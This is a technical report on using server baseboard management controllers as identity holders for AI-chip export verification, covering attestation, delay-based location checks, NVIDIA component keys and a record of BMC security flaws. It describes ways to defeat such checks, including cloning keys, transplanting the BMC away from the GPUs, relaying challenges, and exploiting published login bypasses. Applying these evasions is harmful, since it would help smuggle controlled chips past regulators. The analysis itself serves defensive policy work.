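# Baseboard management controllers as holders of AI server identity, and their record of compromise

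## What a BMC is, and what it would mean for one to identify a server

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer inside a server that lets administrators manage the server remotely. It has its own processor, network port and firmware (the built-in software that a device starts from), and it works independently of the server's main processors. Nearly every data-centre server has one, including those with AI chips.

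Because the BMC is already in the server and on a network, it could also hold a secret cryptographic key that identifies the server to an outside party, such as a government registry of AI chips or a service that checks where those chips are. The reliability of this identity would depend on the security of BMC firmware, which has a long record of serious flaws, and on the tie between the BMC and the graphics processing units (GPUs) that make an AI server worth tracking.

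### What a BMC does and how administrators reach it

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* lists the usual duties of a BMC. It collects temperatures, power draw and fan speeds, installs firmware updates, and changes the settings that govern how the server starts. It also lets an administrator see the server's screen and use its keyboard and mouse over the network. NVIDIA's own DGX H100, a complete AI server, relies on a BMC for this work.

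A BMC can be reached over a network or from the server it manages. Most servers have a dedicated network port for the BMC, which operators normally connect to a separate management network. Over that port, current software uses Redfish, a standard interface in which programs send web requests and receive structured text. Many servers also still accept IPMI, a protocol from the late 1990s, because operators have tools that depend on it. An internal link also connects the BMC to the host, meaning the server's main processors and operating system. Software on the host can use this link to read sensors or update the BMC without going through the management network. Judging the safety of a key inside a BMC therefore requires considering both the host and the network.

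A BMC works while the server is off because it runs on a small standby current, which the power supplies deliver whenever the machine is plugged in. This lets an administrator switch on a server in another country. The BMC stops working when the server is unplugged, for example while it is in a crate.

AI servers can have a second management controller. NVIDIA's HGX, the board of GPUs that server makers buy and build into their own machines, has one called the HMC, along with security chips called ERoTs. The BMC of the whole server is then called the host BMC.

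### Why regulators want AI servers to identify themselves

The United States restricts the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China, but some still get there. On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang was describing whole computers, which is one reason to ask whether the server should have an identity as well as the chip.

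Checking where a server has gone currently relies largely on paperwork and serial numbers. The paperwork is hard to follow because customers may buy from NVIDIA directly, from server builders such as Dell or Supermicro, or through distributors and a diffuse network of resellers, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Serial-number stickers can be put on the wrong machine. Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Supermicro, who allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers, bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. They suggest that inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen and confirm with a cryptographic check of a chip that is powered on.

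Two proposals build on devices that can identify themselves. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, would keep a central registry of chips' serial numbers and owners. BIS could then check different companies' reports for contradictions and require the owners of randomly chosen chips to ship them to a nearby US embassy or trade office within a day or two. The second is a remote location check based on how long a device takes to answer a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, judges such delay-based schemes the most promising approach and recommends pairing them with a registry. The pairing makes sense because a timed answer is of little use to a regulator who doesn't know where the device is supposed to be.

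### Keys, certificates and attestation

Both proposals need a device that can prove which device it is. The device usually does this with a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key secret inside itself and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one. A private key is an identity key when it is unique to one device and the maker vouches for it by issuing a certificate, a short document that names the device, contains its public key and carries the maker's signature.

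Suppose a registry wants to hear from a particular server, and the server's BMC holds an identity key. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The registry sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The BMC adds a report of the firmware it is running, signs the number and the report together with its private key, and returns the result with its certificate.
3. The registry checks the maker's signature on the certificate, and then uses the public key in the certificate to check the BMC's signature.
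4. The registry confirms that the signed number is the one it has just sent, and compares the firmware report with a list of approved versions.

Attestation is a signed answer to a fresh challenge, which shows which device answered and what firmware it reports running. The challenge includes a random number so that nobody can record a good answer and replay it later. The answer includes a firmware report because a device with altered firmware may still have its key. That report can be no more reliable than the component that produces it. Engineers have to assume that some component behaves correctly, and they call that component the root of trust.

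A successful exchange proves only that some device with access to this private key signed this number after the registry sent it. Everything else, including the device's location and the hardware around it, needs further evidence.

### How a delay limits distance

Delay-based checks supply part of that evidence. No signal outruns light, and light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a trusted computer at a known place (a landmark server) sends the challenge and times the answer, the device can be no farther away than

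*distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2*

The travel time is divided by two because the signal travels both ways. If a landmark in Singapore receives a signed answer after 12 milliseconds, and the device needs at least 2 of those to compute the signature, at most 10 milliseconds are left for travel. That is 5 each way, so the device is within 1,000 km. The nearest point of the Chinese mainland is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a signal would take at least 20 milliseconds to travel there and back. The device therefore can't be on the mainland, though its exact location in the region remains unknown.

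The landmark has to choose its assumed processing time and signal speed carefully. It should subtract only the shortest processing time any device could manage, because a device faster than the assumption could be farther away than the formula allows. Subtracting nothing is safe, and in the example it widens the limit to 1,200 km. Radio links and hollow fibres carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, and at that speed the 10 milliseconds of travel would allow 1,500 km.

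Adding delay loosens the limit on how far away a device could be, until the check is no longer useful, but it can't make the device look nearer than it is. Avellar and Grunewald list this among the known evasions, along with using private fibre and fast links to shorten response times. Shortening response times works best against a landmark that estimates distance from typical internet delays, which run well above the physical minimum. A landmark that applies the formula strictly already allows for the fastest route. They also warn that an adversary who takes over a landmark can falsify the timing. They propose a registry that ties each chip to a site and a dense network of landmarks near the countries of concern.

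The cost is small by industry standards. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for firmware development, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. A more serious limitation is that chips can answer only after they are installed and networked, so a server diverted between the port and the data centre never receives a challenge.

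### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's location software

As of early December 2026, the idea was close to becoming law in the United States. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Under the act, chipmakers would have to keep track of where their advanced AI processors are and alert the government to any suspicion that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

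The bill leaves the method fairly open. The committee's text, as Rehman quotes it in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic on-site audits count. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reads these as alternatives from which the Commerce Department would choose. Avellar and Grunewald quote different wording, "mechanisms that implement location verification", which sounds much less permissive. Neither passage requires a particular component to hold a key.

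Congress is deciding whether to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that nearly always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Korea Times reported in November that the Senate version contains the Chip Security Act (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still circulating revised language and that the leaders of both parties in the House favoured adding chip restrictions to the final text. On 4 December The Korea Times still described the Act as under consideration in Congress (*Jensen Huang acknowledges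 Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, disputed in March 2026 whether the tracking can work, calling the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word. Foster also plans a stricter bill under which an advanced GPU would need a verified licence before it could connect. Device identity would then matter considerably more, because a false identity would let someone use the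 chip as well as give it a clean record.

NVIDIA announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an opt-in tool for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that the software only monitors GPUs, so NVIDIA could not switch them off if it learned they had gone to China. NVIDIA explained on general release in May 2026 that a small open-source program on the host collects data about the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service. The program also requests firmware measurements from each GPU, which the GPU signs with a key that traces back to NVIDIA's root of trust. A separate NVIDIA service compares the measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support this signed check. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100,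 the service has only the host program's report, without a signature from the GPU.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use the tool, which had been optional, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). NVIDIA says the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no enforcement procedure or penalty in the announcement, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) found neither a start date nor a method for establishing location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software uses communication delays to locate GPUs. That fits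 Avellar and Grunewald's account of a delay-based system in development at NVIDIA, but the company's May description doesn't mention measuring delays.

### Why a BMC could hold the key

In Fleet Intelligence, the GPU signs. Avellar and Grunewald likewise want chipmakers to give each chip a secret key and store it "via a trusted platform module (TPM) or similar solution". A TPM is a standard security chip that uses keys on request without releasing them. Neither scheme names the BMC as the holder of the key. Using a BMC is a possibility that regulators or server makers might take up, based on what the hardware can already do.

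The case for having the BMC identify the server is reasonable. A GPU can respond only when the server is running and, under Fleet Intelligence, only when the operator has installed the host program. A BMC can respond whenever the server has power, whichever operating system the host runs, if any. It already has a network port, and its maker issues firmware updates. Using it requires no change to the GPU, which matters for the many chips already in service, including Hopper GPUs. A registry would handle one response per server instead of one per GPU, and an HGX board typically has eight GPUs.

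Two of these advantages have drawbacks. A BMC has a network port, but NVIDIA advises operators to keep BMC interfaces on isolated networks and never expose them to the internet. A landmark server outside the data centre would then have to reach the BMC through some kind of gateway, which would add delay. By the formula above, each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the distance limit. The second drawback is more serious, because a scheme that leaves the GPU unchanged gets no evidence from the GPU, and export controls target GPUs.

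### What an answer from a BMC would establish

It helps to keep apart three claims that are easy to run together.

A valid signature shows that a particular BMC answered, provided the private key has never left that BMC. It shows that a particular server answered only if the BMC is also still in the machine for which the maker or the registry recorded it. Concluding that particular GPUs are at a location further requires that the GPUs on record are still in that machine, and that the machine is where the delay check places the BMC. Evidence that the key-holding device and a given GPU share one machine is called binding. An ordinary attestation from a BMC contains no such evidence unless someone designs it in.

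Even a signature that passes every check can mislead, and there are four ways in which it can happen:

- Misuse of a live key: an intruder who controls the BMC has it sign false statements, while the key stays inside the device.
- Cloning: someone copies the identity key, so that a second device can answer as the first.
- Transplant: someone moves the part that holds the key away from the hardware on record with it.
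- Relay: a device passes the challenge to a genuine BMC elsewhere and returns that BMC's answer.

Timing a BMC's response can expose a relay but not a transplant. If an inspector stands beside a working replica and challenges it directly, and the replica relays the challenge to a genuine BMC 1,000 km away, the answer arrives at least 10 milliseconds late, which a timed check would detect. In a transplant, the BMC stays in the approved data centre on standby power while the GPUs work in another country. Timing does not reveal this, because the BMC still answers the nearest landmark promptly, with its own key and unaltered firmware. Some servers carry the BMC on a removable card, so separating it from the GPUs may not require soldering.

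## Which parts of an HGX or DGX system hold identity keys

Several chips in an AI server can sign an attestation. In NVIDIA-designed systems, the BMC usually delivers the signature, while another chip holds the key. That chip's location matters because moving its board to another server also moves the key.

### The two trays of an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* shows that the DGX H100 has two main trays. The motherboard tray carries the CPUs and the host BMC. The GPU tray carries the eight GPUs, the NVSwitch chips that connect them, and the HMC. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* for the newer DGX B300 shows the same division.

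The GPU tray is an HGX board, so other makers' servers can use the same tray with a different host BMC. Dell's PowerEdge XE9680, for example, pairs an HGX H100 board with Dell's own BMC, the iDRAC9, according to Dell's support article *PowerEdge*. The GPU tray always comes from NVIDIA but the maker of the host BMC varies, so a registry that relied on host BMCs would have to accept certificates from every server maker.

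The HMC manages the GPU tray on behalf of the host BMC. Raineri and Ramachandran (2025), in *Aggregating the Redfish Model for Expansion Modules*, explain that many such boards have their own BMC and Redfish interface, and that the system's BMC merges the board's entries into its own, so an administrator deals with one machine at one address. On the DGX H100, NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* directs every firmware update for the GPU tray to a single target called HGX_0, whichever chip needs the update. This arrangement depends on the host BMC and the HMC trusting each other, and NVIDIA has already fixed a flaw that gave host BMC administrators control of the HMC as well.

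The two trays also differ while the server is off. The host BMC still runs, but Dell's is designed not to list the GPU board in that state. The ERoTs, NVIDIA's security chips, keep running through an ordinary restart, so NVIDIA tells operators to activate new ERoT firmware by unplugging all the power supplies and reconnecting them.

### What the ERoT signs

An external root of trust (ERoT) controls the flash memory that stores another component's firmware. It checks that firmware before the component starts. It can also sign a report of what the flash contains, so the component does not need an identity key of its own.

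NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* lists one ERoT for the host BMC and another for the BIOS, the firmware that starts the CPUs. Both run version 04.0058 of the ERoT firmware. For the GPU tray, the guide lists ERoT firmware with a separate version number, along with entries for the HMC and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the maker can reconfigure by loading a file. The motherboard tray also has a TPM, which signs a record of the software the host loaded at startup.

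The most detailed public account of ERoTs, NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, covers a different product, the switch tray of the GB200 rack. It describes two flash chips for each protected component. The ERoT measures the contents of both, along with the two regions that hold its own firmware. Measuring firmware means running it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes.

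According to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026), every ERoT leaves the factory with certificates that lead back to an NVIDIA root certificate, and NVIDIA does not support certificates from anyone else. A government registry therefore could not issue its own certificates to ERoTs. It would have to trust NVIDIA's and keep its own record of which certificate belongs to which server.

The DGX documents name the ERoTs but don't describe their certificates, so applying this rule to the DGX H100 is an inference, though a safe one given NVIDIA's wording. There is even less evidence about HGX boards. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists the management specification for the eight-GPU Hopper board only by its number on a partner portal.

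### The key inside the GPU

The GPU can also sign its own attestation report. A respondent in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* describes how an H100 starts. If the board has an ERoT, the ERoT starts first and checks the firmware of a small security processor inside the GPU. Permanent code inside the GPU then checks that firmware again. Once the GPU is running, firmware on another internal processor handles messages in SPDM, the standard format for attestation between components, and signs the GPU's report.

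The thread also explains why NVIDIA added the ERoT to a GPU that could already check its own firmware. The ERoT controls the flash chip and updates to it, so it was the natural part to check the contents. It also offers "out-of-band" attestation, which uses the management path instead of the host's operating system.

An H100 can therefore give rise to two signatures. One comes from inside the GPU and is direct evidence that this GPU took part. The other comes from the ERoT on the board and shows that the ERoT and the flash it controls are present. A registry that reached an HGX server through its BMC could receive the ERoT's signature and mistake it for the GPU's. The forum answer has less authority than a specification, but it agrees with the division of roles that NVIDIA documents for the switch tray.

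The H100 can sign, but NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence does not use the Hopper signature, so it has no signed report from Hopper GPUs. The forum thread concerns confidential computing, a mode that protects data in the GPU from the host.

### GB200 racks and BlueField cards

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack with 72 GPUs. The GPUs and CPUs sit in 18 compute trays, and nine more trays hold only the NVSwitch chips and the parts that run them. Each tray has its own BMC. The compute trays also have an HMC, at least in the successor rack, the GB300 NVL72. In Lenovo's *compute tray firmware* instructions for that rack, the HMC's update goes through the BMC's address and also updates the CPUs and GPUs.

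The switch tray has five ERoTs, one each for the BMC, the FPGA, the CPU's start-up firmware and each of the two NVSwitches. A TPM attached to the CPU signs measurements of the boot loaders and some start-up settings. NVIDIA issues a certificate chain for each of these keys. None of the keys belongs to a GPU, since the tray has no GPUs. The switch tray has the fullest public documentation of any part of the rack, but it is the least important part for export controls.

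Many AI servers also contain a BlueField card, a network card with its own Arm processor, operating system and BMC. The card's BMC is a third controller in these servers, alongside the host BMC and the HMC. According to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, a root of trust inside the BlueField chip signs for the Arm processor and the network hardware, and a separate ERoT signs for the card's BMC.

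A chain of certificates links the BlueField-3's long-lived identity to the key that signs its measurements. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, the first three certificates come with the firmware image, and the factory writes the fourth into write-protected memory. At every start, the card generates the remaining certificates and keeps them in volatile memory, so they are lost when the power goes off. The last certificate's key signs the measurements.

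The factory certificate gives the card a lasting identity, while the signing key can change without affecting anyone who checks the chain. *Attestation of System Components* (Palmer, Edery and colleagues, 2023) is a specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware. It calls the factory-certified key the device identity key and the signing key the device attestation key. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, and the attestation key signs the reports. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* describes the same structure for a simpler network card.

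Unlike an ERoT, BlueField-3 accepts certificate chains from the customer in additional slots. A registry could in principle place its own certificate there, though requests that come through the card's BMC can use only the slot with NVIDIA's chain. Removing the card from the server also removes the identity it holds.

| Key holder | Where it sits | What it signs | Who issued the certificate | Public documentation |
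|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERoT of the host BMC | DGX motherboard tray | Measurements of the BMC's firmware and its own | NVIDIA | Chip listed for the DGX H100; signing described for the GB200 switch tray |
| ERoT of the BIOS | DGX motherboard tray | Measurements of the BIOS and its own firmware | NVIDIA | As above |
| Host TPM | Motherboard tray | Record of what the host loaded at start-up | Usually the TPM's maker | Chip listed for the DGX H100 |
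| HMC | GPU tray, or GB300 compute tray | Nothing of its own in the public documents | None documented | Role and updates only |
| ERoTs on the GPU tray | HGX board | Measurements of the flash they control and their own firmware | NVIDIA | Firmware listed for the DGX H100; role described in a forum thread |
| GPU | Inside the GPU chip | Measurements of the GPU's own state | NVIDIA | Forum thread for the H100; Fleet Intelligence for Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
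| Five ERoTs | GB200 switch tray | Measurements of the BMC, FPGA, CPU start-up and NVSwitch firmware | NVIDIA | Full |
| TPM | GB200 switch tray, attached to the CPU | Boot loaders and some start-up settings | NVIDIA | Full |
| Root of trust inside BlueField-3 | Removable network card | Measurements of the Arm processor and network hardware | NVIDIA, with room for the customer's own | Full |
| ERoT of the card's BMC | Removable network card | Measurements of that BMC's firmware | NVIDIA | Full |

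The first two rows may not apply to a server from another maker, such as the XE9680, because that maker chooses how to protect its host BMC and BIOS.

### One attestation request, step by step

The GB200 switch tray is the best example, because NVIDIA documents the whole exchange. The verifier is whoever wants the evidence, such as the tray's owner or, in a future scheme, a registry.

1. The verifier connects to the BMC's network port and logs in to its Redfish interface.
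2. It requests the list called ComponentIntegrity, Redfish's standard directory of parts that can attest. The BMC returns five entries, one for each ERoT.
3. The verifier chooses a target, for instance the ERoT that protects the BMC. The target's entry names the component under protection and gives the address of the certificate chain, which the verifier downloads.
4. The verifier sends the BMC a random number of 32 bytes, the number of the certificate slot, and a code that requests all measurements.
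5. The BMC opens a background task and forwards the request to the ERoT as an SPDM message. The message travels over MCTP, a transport for management traffic between chips inside a machine.
6. The ERoT assembles its measurements, made with the SHA-384 hash function, and signs them with its private key under a scheme called ECDSA P-384.
7. The verifier polls the BMC until the task is finished, then downloads the signed measurements.
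8. The verifier checks that the certificates lead to NVIDIA's root, that the signature is valid and covers its random number, and that the measurements match the reference values NVIDIA publishes for approved firmware.

A BlueField card follows the same steps, although NVIDIA's sample response for it lists SHA-512 as the hash function. Its BMC also logs an event for each request, so the owner can see when someone asks for attestation. One of NVIDIA's sample commands for the card has a target named HGX_IRoT_NIC_0, which suggests that some HGX systems use the same scheme, with the host BMC and the HMC both relaying the request.

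The signature in step 6 depends on very little. The private key is one secret number, *d*, of 384 bits. The public key is a point on an elliptic curve, *Q = d × G*, where *G* is a fixed point that everyone knows. There is no practical way to work back from *Q* to *d*. To sign a message whose hash is *h*, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k*, takes a number *r* from the coordinates of the point *k × G*, and computes

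*s = (h + r × d) ÷ k*

with all the arithmetic modulo a fixed prime number. The pair (*r*, *s*) is the signature, 96 bytes long. The verifier computes the point *(h ÷ s) × G + (r ÷ s) × Q* and accepts the signature if the point's coordinate gives *r* again. It does so because *(h + r × d) ÷ s* equals *k*, which makes this the same point that the chip started from.

The ERoT signs the measurements together with the verifier's request, which includes a random number. The signature calculation does not depend on which physical chip performs it, so cloning is possible.

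Two details could cause problems for a registry that adopted this exchange unchanged. First, the switch tray's own operating system offers a second route to the same measurements, in which the verifier can omit the random number and the BMC generates one instead. A verifier that omits it has no proof that the answer is fresh. Second, NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* leaves device-specific values, such as serial numbers, out of the reference files and tells verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value. That is sensible for an operator who wants to know whether the firmware is genuine, but a registry also has to know which tray answered, so it would need to compare the certificate with its own records.

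### Why the exchange is a poor clock

The same steps work badly as a location check because a landmark server could not determine how much of the response time was spent computing. The measurement runs as a background task, and the verifier has to check repeatedly whether it has finished. If the whole exchange took one second and the landmark could subtract none of it as computing time, the distance limit would be 100,000 km. Places on Earth are at most about 20,000 km apart, so any response slower than 200 milliseconds would not rule out any location.

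A workable scheme would need a shorter exchange, in which the chip signs only the random number and the BMC returns the signature immediately. The full measurements could follow later. The hardware does not seem to prevent this, but the documented Redfish interface does not provide it, and someone would have to write and sign new firmware.

Access is another obstacle, because the Redfish interface requires a login and operators have good reason to refuse outsiders an account on a BMC that can switch off the server or replace its firmware. The operator could instead run the request and forward the result, since the signature remains valid no matter who forwards it, but this adds more delay.

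### The BMC as carrier

The BMC collects evidence and passes it on. NVIDIA describes it as a central aggregator and the only part of the system that the outside verifier interacts with. When the target is the BMC's own ERoT, the BMC requests the report containing measurements of its own firmware, but the private key stays in the ERoT.

This arrangement limits the damage from a compromised BMC. An intruder who controls the BMC can block or delay a request, but can't alter the measurements without invalidating the signature, and can't sign with a key the BMC doesn't hold. The intruder could still relay the request to an ERoT in another machine. The verifier would catch that only by comparing the certificate with its record for this server.

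A second weakness is harder to detect. The ERoT measures the firmware stored in flash. If an intruder takes over the running BMC without changing the flash, the ERoT will still sign correct measurements, and the compromised BMC will deliver them.

The signed measurements from the switch tray's TPM do not pass through the BMC. They are available only through the tray's operating system, over two other network ports. A registry that uses both kinds of evidence would have to collect them from different computers on the same tray.

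In Palmer and colleagues' model, every server has a verifier that challenges the devices inside it and decides whether to admit or disable them. The verifier may run on the CPU, in a trusted BMC, or in a separate device or service. If it runs in the BMC, the BMC could check each GPU's signature itself and send the registry one signed statement identifying the server's eight GPUs and confirming that all of them passed.

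This would spare a registry from keeping certificates and reference values for each kind of component. But the registry would then have to trust the BMC's conclusions, not just trust it to deliver messages. An intruder in the BMC could sign a list that still included eight GPUs after they had left the building. If the BMC only carries messages, the registry can check the original signatures, which a compromised BMC cannot forge.

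Palmer and colleagues apply the same caution in their model. A device can relay messages for another device connected to it, as a bridge chip does for a drive, without becoming responsible for that device's trustworthiness. Each device attests for itself, and a device usually corresponds to a part that technicians can replace. An HGX board fits the model well, since its ERoTs and GPUs can attest separately and the HMC can just relay their messages.

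### Factory identities in HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC

Some server makers have put an identity in the BMC itself. HPE describes an Initial Device Identity certificate (IDevID) that its factory installs in its BMC, called iLO, so that a customer can connect servers at a site with no technical staff. When the server is plugged in, iLO presents the certificate to the local network equipment, using an established standard for admitting devices to a network. The equipment checks the certificate and admits the server without anyone typing a password. HPE (2023) pairs the IDevID with a local certificate, the LDevID. Under the standard behind both terms, the maker issues the IDevID and the owner issues the LDevID, so a company can tell its own HPE servers from everyone else's.

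This is an attractive starting point for a registry because the certificate already ships with the product and uses a public standard. But HPE designed it so that a company's network could check whether a connected device is a genuine iLO that the company expects. That check doesn't require any information about GPUs, and the certificate contains none.

iLO also takes on part of the verifier's role. From version 1.10 of iLO 6, according to HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)*, it can challenge plug-in cards and directly attached drives over SPDM, record whether each one passed, and stop the server from starting if one fails. HPE leaves the feature off by default because many components do not yet support SPDM, and while it is off the ComponentIntegrity list is empty. iLO can fetch signed measurements from the devices too, so HPE's design combines the two approaches: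 the BMC gives its own verdict, and the verifier can ask for the evidence behind it.

iLO's own firmware appears in the same list under the heading of the TPM. HPE makes these measurements available only if the server has an operating system installed and the right TPM settings. For these measurements, then, iLO loses the BMC's usual advantage of not depending on the host's software.

Dell goes further than HPE in linking the BMC's identity to the rest of the machine. In *Secured Component Verification* (2021), a review that Dell commissioned, NCC Group, a security consultancy, found that every iDRAC9 carries a unique private key and a certificate that Dell issued for it. Dell uses these to let customers check that nobody has changed a server between the factory and delivery:

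1. After assembly, a program on the server lists the components with their identifying details.
2. Dell signs the list as a certificate, which also contains a public key matching a private key inside the iDRAC, and stores it in the iDRAC.
3. On delivery, the customer starts the server from a clean operating system and runs Dell's checking tool.
4. The tool challenges the iDRAC to prove that it has the private key, which shows that this is the BMC named in the certificate.
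5. The tool lists the components again and reports any differences from the signed list.

This comes closest to a BMC signing for the whole server. Its strength comes from step 4, which is a real attestation with a fresh challenge. Step 5 relies on components reporting their own identifying details, largely through the iDRAC. NCC Group notes that the inventory has no challenge and response, and that in 2021 the iDRAC was the only component whose identity certificate was part of it. The TPM could also attest through a separate mechanism, but the other components only had to report the right details.

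NCC Group judged the design strong against its intended threat, someone tampering with a server in transit. The consultants had source code and a running server, but they excluded factory compromise from the review and did not claim complete coverage. They reviewed Dell's 14th- and 15th-generation servers, which are older than the XE9680. They assumed that the customer wants to detect tampering and runs the check honestly. Under export controls, the customer may be the one who moved the GPUs, and the check runs on a computer the customer controls.

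## Flaws that give an attacker control of a BMC

A BMC that signs for a server, or passes another chip's signature to a registry, is only as trustworthy as whoever controls it. Researchers have published ways to take control of BMCs since at least 2013, and flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026 affect the controllers in current AI servers.

An attacker can have two degrees of control over a BMC. A BMC administrator can use every function the BMC offers, such as the remote console, the power switch and firmware updates. Someone who can run their own code on the BMC can also change how those functions behave, read the BMC's memory and make it report false information. An administrator account doesn't normally allow this, just as a phone's owner can change its settings but can't rewrite its operating system.

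Public databases give each flaw a CVE number, which starts with a year, and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. The score reflects how the attacker reaches the device, what rights the attacker needs and how much damage follows. A score of 9.8 means anyone who can reach the device over a network can take it over without logging in. A 10.0 means the damage also spreads beyond the flawed component.

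### Getting in without a login

One of the best-documented flaws of this kind is CVE-2017-12542 in HPE's iLO 4, the BMC in its ProLiant Gen8 and Gen9 servers. It let anyone who could reach an iLO 4 over the network skip the login and run code on it. HPE (2017) scored its severity 9.8 out of 10 and credited Fabien Périgaud of Airbus. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scored it 10.0 in *CVE-2017-12542* (2018). In *Subverting your server through its BMC*, Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny (2018) also attacked the host from the BMC and planted a backdoor in the BMC's firmware.

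Airbus reported the flaw on 27 February 2017. HPE released a fixed version, 2.53, 67 days later, on 5 May, but did not mention the flaw until its security bulletin of 24 August. For those 111 days, customers had no particular reason to install the update. Périgaud and colleagues counted the iLO 4 interfaces visible on the internet and the versions they were running. In September 2017, about 15% of some 3,600 had a fixed version. By January 2018, eight months after the fix, the share was about a third.

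OpenBMC is open-source BMC firmware that IBM, NVIDIA and other makers build into their products. Google's security researchers found a flaw in it, CVE-2021-39296, that let an outsider become a BMC's administrator without a password by sending it crafted IPMI messages. OSV's *CVE-2021-39296* (2021) lists version 2.9 as affected, gives the flaw a severity score of 10.0 and dates its publication to 9 September 2021. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE 2021-39296* covers the POWER9 servers that used the affected code. The security database Vulners dates that bulletin to 2 December, twelve weeks after the flaw became public.

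Fixes can also stall between the open-source project and the companies that ship its code. binreaper (2026), a pseudonymous researcher, audited OpenBMC's web server, which according to the audit runs in NVIDIA's DGX systems and on the BMCs of BlueField cards. The audit found three ways to knock the BMC offline without a login, and a login bypass that works only if an operator has chosen a particular certificate setting. The project merged fixes for two of the four flaws 57 days after the report, and the login bypass was still open in mid-May 2026. A maintainer declined to request a CVE number. Many manufacturers' security teams watch CVE feeds, so those teams had no signal to ship the fixes, and Intel was still offering an affected firmware file for download.

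The most consequential recent flaw, CVE-2024-54085, was in MegaRAC, the firmware AMI sells to many server makers. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, found the flaw, which has a severity score of 10.0. It let an outsider with access to the BMC's Redfish interface create an administrator account without logging in. AMI issued a fix in March 2025, which each server maker then had to build into its own firmware. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* confirmed the flaw on the HPE Cray XD670, an AI server with eight H100 GPUs, running the latest firmware then available. The test shows that the XD670's BMC runs AMI's firmware instead of iLO, so a registry could not assume that every HPE server carries the factory identity that HPE installs in iLO. Eclypsium had reported another login bypass in AMI's firmware, CVE-2023-34329,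 in 2023.

In April 2026, Cisco fixed ten flaws in its own controller, the worst of which gave an outsider administrator access without a login, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords* (2026). In August, HD Moore of the security company runZero presented *Lights Out* (2026), a survey that reports 123 confirmed flaws in the firmware of 31 makers, 23 of them critical or high in severity. Most require a login, but four sequences of flaws, in the firmware of three makers, give an attacker administrator access without one.

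runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026) lists OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC and AMI MegaRAC among the affected products. TechSpot adds systems from NVIDIA that derive from OpenBMC. On iLO 4, Moore's team ran code without logging in and read out the administrator password that HPE sets at the factory. They found 694 iLO controllers in service that still used the factory password, 669 of them iLO 4. HPE's last release for iLO 4 was version 2.82, so a fix may never come.

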